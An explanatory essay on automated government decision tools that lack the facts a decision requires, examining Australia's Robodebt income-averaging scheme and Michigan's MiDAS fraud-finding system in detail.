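# Why governments deploy AI below the capability the decision requires

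## What it means for a tool to fall short of a decision

Public agencies use software to work out benefits, look for fraud, review contracts and summarise interviews. Since the early 2010s, agencies in Australia, the United States and the Netherlands have raised debts, accused people of fraud and marked contracts for cancellation using tools that did not receive, or could not represent, the facts the decisions depended on. Some of these tools were artificial intelligence (AI) in the usual sense, while others only did arithmetic.

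Services Australia, the agency that pays Australia's unemployment benefit, JobSeeker Payment, calculates each payment from what the person earned in that fortnight. At late 2026 rates, a single person with no children can earn A$150 a fortnight without reducing the payment. Each dollar between A$150 and A$256 reduces it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$256 reduces it by 60 cents, until the payment reaches zero at an income of A$1,557.17.

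Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when he earns nothing. The rule entitles him to the full payment. A tool that has only his yearly income divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income his payment should have been A$499.40 lower, so the tool reports an overpayment of that amount in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$6,492.20 in total. The arithmetic is correct, but he owes nothing. A better calculation would not help, because many patterns of fortnightly income add up to the same yearly total, and the rule gives different payments for them. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts from averages of this kind between 2015 and 2019, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts.

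### Required facts, stakes and two kinds of decision

The required facts are those that the law or the purpose of a decision makes decisive, at the level of detail that matters. The tool in the example had an accurate figure for the man's income, but for the wrong period, so it lacked a required fact. The definition includes purpose because some decisions have no detailed statute behind them. An agency may be free to choose which contracts to end, but it cannot choose sensibly without knowing what each contractor does.

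A capability shortfall is the gap between what a decision requires and what the tool can take in and judge correctly with the inputs it receives. It therefore depends on both the tool and the decision. A yearly income figure gives the wrong result in a fortnightly benefit calculation, but it is the right input for a yearly income tax. An excellent model that receives one page of a file falls short, and so does a poor model that receives all of it.

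How much a shortfall matters depends on how badly a wrong decision harms the person affected, how hard it is to reverse, and how many people it reaches. The stakes are usually highest when an agency uses a tool to make a determination, an official decision that settles someone's rights or debts, such as a finding of fraud or a refusal of benefit. In risk selection, an agency uses a score only to choose which cases an official will examine. A bad selection may still worry an innocent person and make them spend an afternoon finding old payslips, but the official can then discover what the tool missed. How well this protects people depends on the quality of the examination. If officials treat a high score as evidence of guilt, or stop payments while they look, risk selection becomes close to a determination.

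### Three kinds of system

In the oldest kind of tool, a computer follows fixed rules that people wrote, so the same input always produces the same output. The tool does not learn from data, and most people would not call it AI. It can use only the facts its designers made a field for, and if a rule is wrong, it is wrong for everyone it covers.

A statistical risk score is based on past cases. Developers take records whose outcomes they know, such as claims that investigators found to be false, and a program works out which features went along with that outcome, perhaps age or the number of times a claimant changed address. For a new case, the program combines the same features into a number. A high number means that the case resembles earlier ones that turned out badly, but it is not evidence of anything this claimant did.

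A large language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text and that produces text in reply to text. It can summarise a file or categorise a contract without anyone first defining data fields for the contents, which makes it appealing to offices that handle many documents. Its context window limits how much text it can refer to at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the instructions, documents and reply all count towards the limit. Accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, according to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's technical documentation for its Claude models. A model can therefore process a file poorly even when the file fits in the window.

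### Five ways to fall short

Sometimes a tool never receives a fact the decision requires. For example, a hypothetical housing office might use a program that cancels the applications of people who have not confirmed their address, but has no connection to the mailbox where the confirmations arrive. The output doesn't show the problem, because a cancellation looks the same whether or not a confirmation is waiting in the mailbox.

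An agency may also replace the fact a decision requires with a proxy that is easier to obtain. For example, the law may reduce a benefit for couples who share a household, while the software checks whether two people share a postal address. Agencies are drawn to proxies because their records already contain them, and many are harmless. Errors arise when the proxy and the required fact differ, as with lodgers or siblings who share an address but are not a couple, and these may be the very cases the tool picks out.

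Truncated input is a document that has been cut to a fixed length before the tool reads it. For example, a program might summarise only the first ten pages of each disability claim when the specialist's diagnosis is on page 40. The cut often happens outside the model. When a request by itself exceeds the context window of a Claude model, Anthropic's programming interface returns an error instead of shortening the text. If an agency connects to a model this way and loses the end of its files, the software around the model cut them. Chat products can drop the oldest text as a conversation grows.

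A tool can also fall short because its model or data are stale. A model is stale when better models or changed circumstances have overtaken it, and data are stale when they no longer describe the present. For example, an agency might score this year's claimants with a model built on claims from before a change in the law, and take their addresses from a register that nobody has corrected for two years. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a matter of reliability: a system that passes every check today may fail soon after a change in policy or population, or once people adjust their behaviour to its predictions. A better model on the market makes an older one inadequate only if it gets required facts right that the older one gets wrong.

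Finally, the tool may predict something other than what the law makes decisive. For example, a statute may punish deliberate lies while the tool predicts which forms will contain errors. The usual real example is from criminal courts, where developers want to predict who will reoffend but have data only on who was arrested again. Coston and colleagues warn that a model that looks accurate about arrests may be quite inaccurate about crime. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this target-construct mismatch in *Against Predictive Optimization*, their critique of basing decisions about people on machine predictions of what they will do. They add that a correct prediction can still lead to a bad decision. A judge who sets higher bail because a tool predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely.

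A reasonable reply to this last worry is to test whether the substitute target tracks the real one. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child abuse and neglect, predicted removal from the home because they could not observe harm directly. They then checked the scores against hospital records and found that children with higher scores were also at greater risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay for injury. They therefore defended removal as a reasonable proxy for harm. This is a good check, and it supports using the score to decide which reports to look at first, but not concluding that a particular child has been harmed.

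The five overlap. In the JobSeeker example the fortnightly figures never reached the tool, and the average was a proxy for them.

### What a shortfall is not

Official algorithms are most often criticized for bias, which is a different problem from falling short of a decision. A biased tool treats some groups worse than others, but a tool can treat all groups alike and still fall short, as a coin toss would. Coston and colleagues argue that validity, meaning that a system predicts what its designers think it predicts, comes before fairness, because without it fairness is very hard to assess. A court that knows a tool predicts arrests with equal error rates across groups still knows little about whether it predicts crime fairly. The two problems can share a cause. Arrest rates differ by race even for some crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates, so using arrests as a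 stand-in for crime also introduces bias.

Software can also carry out an unlawful policy perfectly. If a ministry orders staff to refuse a benefit to everyone born abroad, and the law forbids that, a program that finds every such person does not fall short. Improving a less accurate program would only lead to more unlawful refusals. But where a statute specifies the facts a decision requires, a tool that can't establish them falls short, and deciding without them may also break the law.

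Misuse of a capable tool is harder to separate from a shortfall. Some cases are clearly just misuse, such as an official looking up a neighbour in an accurate database. But suppose a score works well for choosing which claims to audit, and a manager orders staff to stop payment on every claim above a certain number. That is misuse, but it is also a shortfall because nobody has shown that the score can support a decision to stop payment. Whether a tool falls short depends on the decision the agency actually makes with it, which may not be the one in the manual.

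### Accurate on average

Agencies and vendors often describe a tool with one accuracy figure, which can be true without showing whether the tool is accurate enough for the decision. The yearly average is the extreme case. By definition, its errors across the 26 fortnights sum to zero, but in the example it was wrong by A$1,000 in every fortnight.

The errors in payments do not cancel in the same way. The rule calculates the reduction from each fortnight's income, but the tool calculates it from the average. Because the rate of reduction changes at A$150 and again at A$256, the results can differ even when the average is correct. If a woman receives the benefit all year and alternates between earning nothing one fortnight and A$300 the next, the rule takes A$79.40 off every second payment. Her average is A$150, at which there is no reduction, so the method that gave the unemployed man a false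 debt takes nothing off her payments.

Averaging is safe only when income is steady, which was rare among the people to whom the method applied. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for Australia's royal commission into Robodebt and described the results on the site Austaxpolicy. Among benefit recipients with income, the share whose income stayed stable over the financial year ranged from under 3% of those on youth payments to between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 90% of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight, and for more than 80% the difference exceeded A$200.

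Suppose a fraud-detection tool screens 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are cheating, and flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest claimants. It classifies about 95% of all claimants correctly. It also flags 900 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so only about one in six or seven flagged people has cheated. The tool could still be quite useful for choosing which files to investigate, since officials who picked files at random would find one cheat in a hundred. But if the agency sent every flagged person a finding of fraud, it would accuse 4,950 innocent people with a tool it could truthfully call 95% accurate. To judge whether the tool is adequate for that decision, the agency would need to know how often the people the tool flags have cheated, and what happens to those flagged wrongly.

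### The assumption that the tool works

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to whether deployed AI systems work. They discuss how to make a system ethical without first asking whether it does its job or brings any benefit. Raji and co-authors used case studies to classify the types of failure, and pointed to policy and organisational remedies that are easier to see once one stops assuming that the product works.

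*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products whose promised function is impossible, recommends that regulation in general concentrate on whether systems work, partly so that critics can oppose a product without having to repeat the vendor's inflated claims. Coston and colleagues criticize the ethics checklists that developers fill in before a release, because asking whether the team has completed every step assumes that the system will go into use. They would prefer a discussion of whether a model is appropriate for the setting at all.

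The argument dates from 2022, and AI has improved enormously since, at least at reading documents. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a context window of one million tokens for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. It equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million is roughly 2,500 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an input limit of 922,000 tokens, or some 2,300 pages by the same measure. The price is not prohibitive either. At the US$8 per million input tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, reading a 500-page file with the company's most capable general model costs about US$1.60, plus a charge for the answer.

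Progress of this kind changes what we can infer about an agency from a tool's shortfall. By late 2026, the technology no longer limits tools to processing only the opening of a long document. If an agency's tool still does so, somebody chose that tool, kept an old one, or signed a contract that provided nothing better, for reasons that may have been good or bad. The agency would still have to test a stronger model on its own files, because accuracy declines with document length. But a stronger model cannot replace missing records. If an agency has never collected a man's fortnightly earnings, no model can work them out from his annual income, and the agency will have to ask him or his employer.

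## Robodebt: yearly income used to judge fortnightly entitlement

Until 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and later became Services Australia, compared the income that recipients had declared with the pay that employers had reported to the tax office. Each year it picked about 20,000 files in which the gap was large and an overpayment seemed likely. A compliance officer read each file, asked the recipient if there was a simple explanation and, if there wasn't, required the employer to provide more specific pay information. The comparison was used only to choose files. The officer then found out what the person had earned and when, which could lead to a debt.

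Robodebt used the same comparison to decide that people owed money. "Robodebt" is a nickname; Services Australia lists four official names for successive versions between 2015 and 2019, including the Online Compliance Intervention, which the department launched in 2016. The system followed fixed rules and was not AI in the usual sense.

Much of what the public knows about the scheme comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which had the power to compel evidence. Catherine Holmes led it from August 2022 to July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces most of the overview in her final report. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) covers the rest of the report chapter by chapter.

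### From mismatch to debt

Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each employee during the financial year, which runs from July to June. They also gave the period of employment, but they could give it as the whole year, so someone who had worked only from February to April could appear to have worked all year. Human Services obtained these figures, and its program compared them with the income the person had declared while on benefit. If the two differed, the department sent the person a letter that gave the employer's total and the period, and told them to explain the difference online.

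Recipients who still had payslips could supply them. Otherwise the program divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the period, whether the person did not reply, did not explain the difference, or agreed with the total. If the averaged figure for a fortnight was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the program recorded an overpayment. It summed the overpayments into a debt, and the department added a 10% penalty.

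People who logged on and saw the right employer and yearly income confirmed both, as the letter instructed. Nobody warned them that the department would then spread that income over the whole period, including months when they had not worked. The debt notices did not explain the calculation either.

The department collected debts from current recipients by deducting money from their payments. In the *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, the commission says these deductions began automatically 28 days after the notice unless the person had agreed to a repayment plan. Former recipients who did not respond could get calls from debt collectors or lose their tax refunds. The department could also stop people with unpaid debts from leaving the country. The commission found that the debts often ran to thousands of dollars.

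### A simplified example

Suppose a woman on benefit can earn A$100 a fortnight before her payment is reduced, and then loses 50 cents of it for each dollar above that. (The real rules were more complicated.) She earns A$1,200 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no income. She correctly declares zero each fortnight she is on benefit, and she is entitled to the full payment.

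Her employer reports A$15,600 for the financial year and gives no narrower dates. The program divides this by 26 and gets A$600 a fortnight, which is A$500 above the free amount, so it calculates an overpayment of A$250 for each fortnight she was on benefit. Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$3,250, and the penalty raises it to A$3,575, although she owes nothing.

Suppose a man earned A$600 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for the same 13 fortnights, and declared no income. His employer would also report A$15,600, and the program would give him the same A$3,250 debt, which he would actually owe. No calculation could have distinguished the honest claimant from the one who hid his wages, because the department had identical figures for both.

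If the woman's employer had reported the dates of the 13 fortnights she worked, averaging would have put A$1,200 in each of them, when she was not on benefit, and she would have had no debt. Whether she received a false bill therefore depended on how her employer's payroll office filled in a form. Exact dates would not have helped people whose hours changed from week to week while they were on benefit.

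### Five departures from earlier practice

Human Services had averaged income before 2015 and had matched data with the tax office for years, so it could describe the scheme as a continuation of existing practice. The commission listed five ways in which the scheme differed from that practice.

| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a debt | A mismatch with tax office data gave officers a reason to look further | The tax office figure was itself enough, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it |
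| Finding the facts | Officers read the file, spoke to the recipient and used legal powers to question employers | Recipients had to disprove the figure or face a debt and a penalty |
| Averaging | Officers used it in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that it matched their actual income | The program applied it whenever the recipient had not supplied other information that the department accepted |
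| Staff | Compliance officers handled the reviews | The department expected most cases to run online from start to finish, with little or no work by staff |
| Period | Officers reviewed one year at a time | The department pursued several past years together, going back about five years |

The commission regarded the new weight given to tax office data as the main change. Removing the officers affected the information available to the tool just as much, because they had obtained the fortnightly figures. Without them, the program could get those figures only from recipients, who often could not provide them. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the department was now asking about pay from as long as five years before. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits.

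Rechecking past years was also less worthwhile than it seemed, because a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and officers had already checked the 20,000 or so most promising files from each year. The commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money there was to find.

According to the Attorney-General's Department, the commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, but the scheme also used averaging when staff were involved. In 2015, before the online system was ready, staff ran a manual version and raised averaged debts when people did not respond. In early 2017 the department restored a manual step before any averaging, yet over the three financial years from 2017–18, between 52% and 66% of debts still involved averaging. Staff offer little protection if they only process an averaged figure. Officers before the scheme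 protected people because they could get the missing information and had to do so before raising a debt.

### What the department could have known about its accuracy

Averaging gave the right answer only if a person's pay was steady over exactly the period the employer reported. Peter Whiteford's analysis for the commission, described in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings while the scheme was in force, and that many people were on payments for only part of a financial year, like the woman in the example. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Whiteford singled out students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. If a student finishes a degree in November and starts a full-time job in January, averaging over the tax year spreads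 the salary across fortnights when the student was on a benefit.

Whiteford's *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* covered the policies that encouraged recipients to take part-time work alongside their benefits, and he judged averaging completely inconsistent with what governments had done since the 1980s. Averaging misrepresented the income of people who did as the policy intended and took casual shifts. His data came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy and law, so the government presumably had the records to do a similar check before the scheme began.

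In 2014, Human Services compared debts it had calculated by averaging income with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% of the averaged amounts were different. Some of the differences may have been small, so the comparison does not show how much averaging overcharged people. But the department's own analysis showed that the bills it was proposing to send would nearly always be for the wrong amount.

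### A budget proposal with no mention of averaging

Lawyers at Social Services advised in the same year that a debt calculated by averaging income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", because the Social Security Act made entitlement depend on what a person earned or received in each fortnight. Policy staff gave similar advice. In January 2015 a senior Social Services official again objected strongly.

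Human Services responded by removing the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from its next draft of the brief for ministers. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a version on 20 February 2015 that recorded that the plan would need a change in the law. But the budget proposal less than two weeks later stated that it needed no legislation. The text that went to the Cabinet's budget committee on 25 March promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", and the committee approved it.

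The commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed, because the number of reviews was the same and the expected savings were nearly the same. It also pointed out that the missing legislation would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had already received their benefits. Parliament and the public would certainly have resisted that. The government wanted savings, and it expected the whole package, of which this measure was the largest part, to bring in A$1.7 billion over five years.

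Cabinet approved the tool without learning how it would calculate debts. Had ministers on the committee known that it averaged yearly income across fortnights, they might still have approved it, but somebody would have had to defend the method. The commission thought that if the legal advice had gone to Cabinet with the proposal, it might have prompted questions, and the need for legislation might well have become obvious. The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why a plan that had needed legislation in February no longer did in March.

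### The pilot and the rollout

Between May and June 2015, Human Services tried the process by hand on two groups, of 1,000 and 1,600 recipients. About 60% did not respond to its attempts to contact them, a much higher share than the budget had assumed. The process used averaging for people who did not respond. In extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the commission therefore found that at full scale 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were "probably inaccurate, because they were based on averaging".

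The pilot measured replies, not the accuracy of debts, so "probably" is an inference from how averaging affects irregular incomes, and the 2014 comparison supports it. Human Services planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from the first three financial years, 2010–11 to 2012–13, and 60% of that is about 520,000. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department. An email in November 2015 recorded that the brief would not go to her, and the commission could not establish whether she had otherwise heard the results.

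The manual programme had already started on 1 July. The online system followed in July 2016 with a limited release to about 1,000 people, and in September the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. Its officers had once reviewed that many files in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilot or the manual programme, or tested the screens on the people who would have to use them.

The system added several errors to those caused by averaging. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms. Letters went to addresses that were years old, or to online accounts that former recipients no longer opened. The department also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

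According to the department's own figures, by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those whose cases had gone through the online system. Public debate at the time focused on a different figure. The department had disclosed that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. But the 80% included averaged debts that no one had checked, so a person who never received the letter and was wrongly billed was counted as a success.

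News reports that summer described wrong debts, people who first heard of their debts from a debt collector, and a young man's suicide. Two mothers later gave evidence to the commission about sons who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and the commission was confident that these were not the only such deaths. Much of the harm was irreversible, even if the money was refunded.

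### Warnings from staff and the deception of the Ombudsman

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw in 2015 that the process could not find the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, who in the commission's view failed to engage with her concerns.

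That same month another long-serving employee told a journalist about five errors in the system, including doubled income, payments it should have left out of the calculation, and penalties where none were due. Most seriously for the people affected, the employee said officers "are not allowed to check the results" against evidence the person or employer had already provided. If so, the department sometimes billed people based on an average when it already had the required facts in its files. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, dictated a reply to the journalist in less than 15 minutes, and it did not address the incorrect debts.

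The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had meanwhile opened an inquiry into the scheme, including whether it was lawful. The 2014 legal advice would have been decisive, but officials from Social Services did not mention it at a meeting on 16 January 2017. They then obtained new advice from one of the lawyers who had worked on the 2014 advice. It accepted averaging "as a last resort" and cited no legislation or case law. In February they gave the Ombudsman the new advice but withheld the 2014 advice.

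The Ombudsman's staff kept asking, and on 1 March they received both. The officials said Human Services had met the earlier concern by changing its process after 2014 to let people correct the tax office figures. This was false, because the plan had always included that step. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 listed many technical problems but accepted that the system raised accurate debts on the information available and that its rules reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report against critics. In 2019 a later Ombudsman's draft raised the question of legality again, and the department persuaded his office to remove that section.

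An outside reviewer can judge a tool only on what the agency discloses. The Ombudsman examined the program's rules in some detail and still missed the flaw. The agency had compared averaged debts with the correct ones and found that nearly all of them differed, but the rules would not have revealed this.

### "Best available evidence"

Officials' main defence was that they used averaging only when a person had been given the chance to provide better information and had not taken it, and that a decision-maker is entitled to act on the best evidence available at the time. Renée Leon, who headed Human Services from late 2017, gave evidence that her chief counsel had reassured her in these terms in 2018.

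The arguments in defence of Robodebt deserve consideration. Recipients have a legal duty to report changes in their income, and they are better placed than the department to know what they earned. The tax office figures came from employers, who had nothing to gain from a benefit claim. And if an agency could never act without a reply, anyone it had overpaid could keep the money by ignoring its letters.

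The Attorney-General's Department records the commission's answer that the phrase "last resort" has no particular legal status. A decision needs "the best evidence which can actually support the decision to be made". A yearly total can show that someone earned money during the year, but not what they earned in a particular fortnight unless other evidence shows that their pay was steady. Using averaging only after other methods have failed does not change what it can prove.

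Averaging was not really a last resort, because the department could legally require employers to provide pay records, and its officers had done so before 2015. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside a Robodebt debt because averaging could not prove it. He directed the department to recalculate from the fortnightly salary records, which it could obtain using its legal powers. The department did not appeal. It generally followed such rulings in the individual case but went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people learned of them.

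The department also averaged the income of people who had responded and confirmed the yearly total. For the others, failure to reply was weak evidence of anything. The pilot had shown that most people would not reply, and many of them had moved, did not understand the letter, or thought their dealings with the department were over.

Under the older practice, if someone deliberately ignored letters, an officer could write to their employer. This was slow, and the department did not have the staff to do it for 866,857 cases. But it could write to employers where the sum at stake was worth the work, and the data match had been meant to identify those cases.

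The commission accepted averaging as legitimate where other evidence showed that the average reflected the person's actual income, for example if they confirmed that their pay had been regular.

### The end of the scheme, and what followed

By August 2018 Social Services had a draft opinion from the law firm Clayton Utz that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. Nobody finalised or acted on it. Two recipients took the matter to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers warned that averaging could not establish the debt, and the department recalculated the debt as nil using other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

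It did, however, ask the Solicitor-General for advice, which he gave in September 2019. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes him as advising that averaged tax data "cannot, without more, support a conclusion" that someone had received too much. In November the government settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared as part of the settlement that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Because the government had conceded, the court made this declaration without a full contest, but it agreed with what the government's own lawyers had been advising, on and off, since 2014.

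On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million, against a budgeted A$4.77 billion, and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

A Robodebt class action was settled for A$112 million before the commission uncovered how much officials had known. In June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million goes to about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The payments are due before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In September, Parliament passed a law so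 that the compensation will not count as income and reduce anyone's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

The commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in 2026. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the two departments prepared the 2015 budget proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the key admissions they made to it could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was not enough.

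### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, two of them on automated decisions in general. It asked the federal government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). It said that where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to a review, and departmental websites should disclose the automation and explain in plain language how it works. It also said agencies should make their "business rules and algorithms" available for independent experts to examine. The commission asked the government to consider a new or expanded body with power to monitor and audit automated decision-making, covering its technical aspects and its effects on fairness, bias and ease of use (recommendation 17.2).

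Publication would have helped somewhat with Robodebt. Anyone who knows how casual work is paid can see what is wrong with dividing yearly income by 26, and a debt notice that showed the calculation would have given people something to challenge. But the flaw was known within the first few months. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, described it to the minister in December 2016, and the government carried on for almost three more years. An auditor would have had a better chance, provided that it could see the 2014 comparison and the pilot results. But the recommendation gives the body power to monitor and audit systems and does not mention a power to stop them.

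Neither recommendation requires an agency to show, before it starts, that its tool has the facts the decision requires. The commission's proposals on the budget process come closer. Under recommendation 15.2, any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation would go to Cabinet with the proposal. Under 15.5, departments would have to document the assumptions behind measures of this kind and the sources of their data. Had 15.2 applied in March 2015, the lawyers' objection to averaging would have gone to the ministers who approved the proposal.

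## MiDAS: fraud findings made without the claimant's file

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged wages much as Robodebt did, but over the 13 weeks of a quarter instead of the 26 fortnights of a year. Unlike Robodebt, its program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), also concluded that claimants had lied. Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. The agency therefore needed to know what the person had earned in each week on benefit, what they had told the agency, and whether any false statement was deliberate. MiDAS often had no weekly earnings data, sometimes lacked the person's own statements, and had no way to establish intent.

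MiDAS applied if-then rules written by people, known as logic trees, so it was not AI in the usual sense. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, the agency let it decide fraud cases without human review.

### From a wage report to a seized tax refund

Five claimants later sued in federal court, and Judge Lawson's 2020 ruling in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* gives the fullest account of the process. A case usually began when MiDAS compared the wages employers reported each quarter with the weeks in which a person had drawn benefits. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If an employer did not, the program divided the total by 13 and assigned an equal share to each week. As in Robodebt, this could put wages in weeks when the person had not worked. Staff could also open a case after an employer objected, for example by saying that the person had resigned.

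MiDAS then generated a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, and why they believed they were entitled to them. The second question had eight answers to choose from, including "I needed the money", which almost anyone who has lost a job could truthfully tick. People could add a statement and evidence, but the form did not clearly explain what had made the agency suspicious. If they ticked "I needed the money", or either of the answers saying that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, the logic tree led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied any intent.

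People had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post, and not replying also led to a finding of intentional fraud. The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes, reported that most of the misrepresentation cases it reviewed had ended this way. Robodebt also left recipients to disprove the agency's figures, but failing to reply there led to a debt rather than a finding of dishonesty.

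Many people had little chance to reply. Those who had chosen paperless contact received an email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. The rest got a letter at their last known address, and the agency kept writing to that address even when the post office returned the letters. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so some recipients had long since stopped dealing with the agency.

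After a finding, the program issued two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The other said the person's actions indicated an intention to mislead, but not why the agency believed this. The penalty was normally twice the overpayment if that was under US$500, and four times if it was US$500 or more. Including the overpayment, the bill would be US$1,497 for someone who owed US$499 and US$2,500 for someone who owed US$500, plus interest of 1% a month. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. The agency could then intercept their tax refunds and, if that did not cover the debt, take money from their wages.

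Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, drew benefits in the first half of 2013, and her former employer later said she had resigned. She did not answer the questionnaire. In May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud and billed her US$7,095 plus a US$28,380 penalty. She may have seen the form, because someone opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. But even if she ignored it, that is not evidence that she lied about leaving her job. The agency reversed the finding in February 2017.

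### Records that did not reach the program

MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, and the agency had to convert the old records for the new system. Appeal decisions and consultants' reports that the Detroit Free Press obtained contain evidence that the conversion went wrong, which the agency would neither confirm nor deny. The newspaper described them in an article that Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

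Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, quit his job in August 2013, less than two months before MiDAS started, and told the agency so. People who quit usually do not qualify for benefits, and the agency denied his claim. It then accused him of fraud. At his hearing, an agency representative confirmed that his report had been accurate and conceded that he had committed no fraud. On 29 April 2014 the administrative law judge, Winston Wheaton, threw out the finding and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The finding had taken no account of Kester's statement, a required fact that the agency had already received.

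Other records had disappeared. In August 2014 a judge learned that the agency could not find its June 2013 decision on a woman's benefits because it predated MiDAS. In May 2015 a supervisor at the appeals office sent a case back because nobody could re-create the agency's decision from the old computer system.

CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that managed the project for the state, reported in May 2014 that two staff members were working on earned-income cases carried over from the old system, for which "source documentation is often no longer available". In September 2014, it reported that work connected with old cases made up 33% of the agency's workload. In both reports, it mostly praised MiDAS for efficiency.

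New documents could also fail to reach MiDAS. When claimants posted or faxed papers, staff scanned them into a separate archive called FileNet. CSG noted in September 2014 that the scanning software was "not fully integrated with MiDAS". Nathan Gazza of Marquette had faxed his form, and on 6 January 2015 Judge Elizabeth Haugen reversed the finding against him because MiDAS "cannot read documents that are scanned into FileNet". A staff member could have opened the archive and read the fax. A current language model could also read it if the agency connected the model to the archive, but neither could recover a record that the conversion had destroyed.

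The Free Press suggested that missing data helped explain the system's error rate, which fits what happened to Kester and Gazza. But nobody has published a count of cases like theirs. Judging by the reasons the state later gave for reversing findings, averaged wages and unanswered questionnaires seem to have been larger causes.

### What the 93% measures

In 2016 the state re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made automatically and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports these figures and says that the system had flagged 53,633 cases in all. The 93% reversal rate depends on which findings the reviewers re-examined and what they required as proof.

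The 93% reversal rate does not mean that 93% of the claimants had received the right amount of benefit or had been honest. When the state finished a wider review in August 2017, it said that in most reversals the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. According to Lawson, examiners in the wider review overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to respond, so they probably also cleared some people who had lied. Two of the five plaintiffs in Lawson's case, Kristen Mendyk and Khadija Cole, admitted fraud in bankruptcy settlements, though people may admit things in a settlement to end a dispute.

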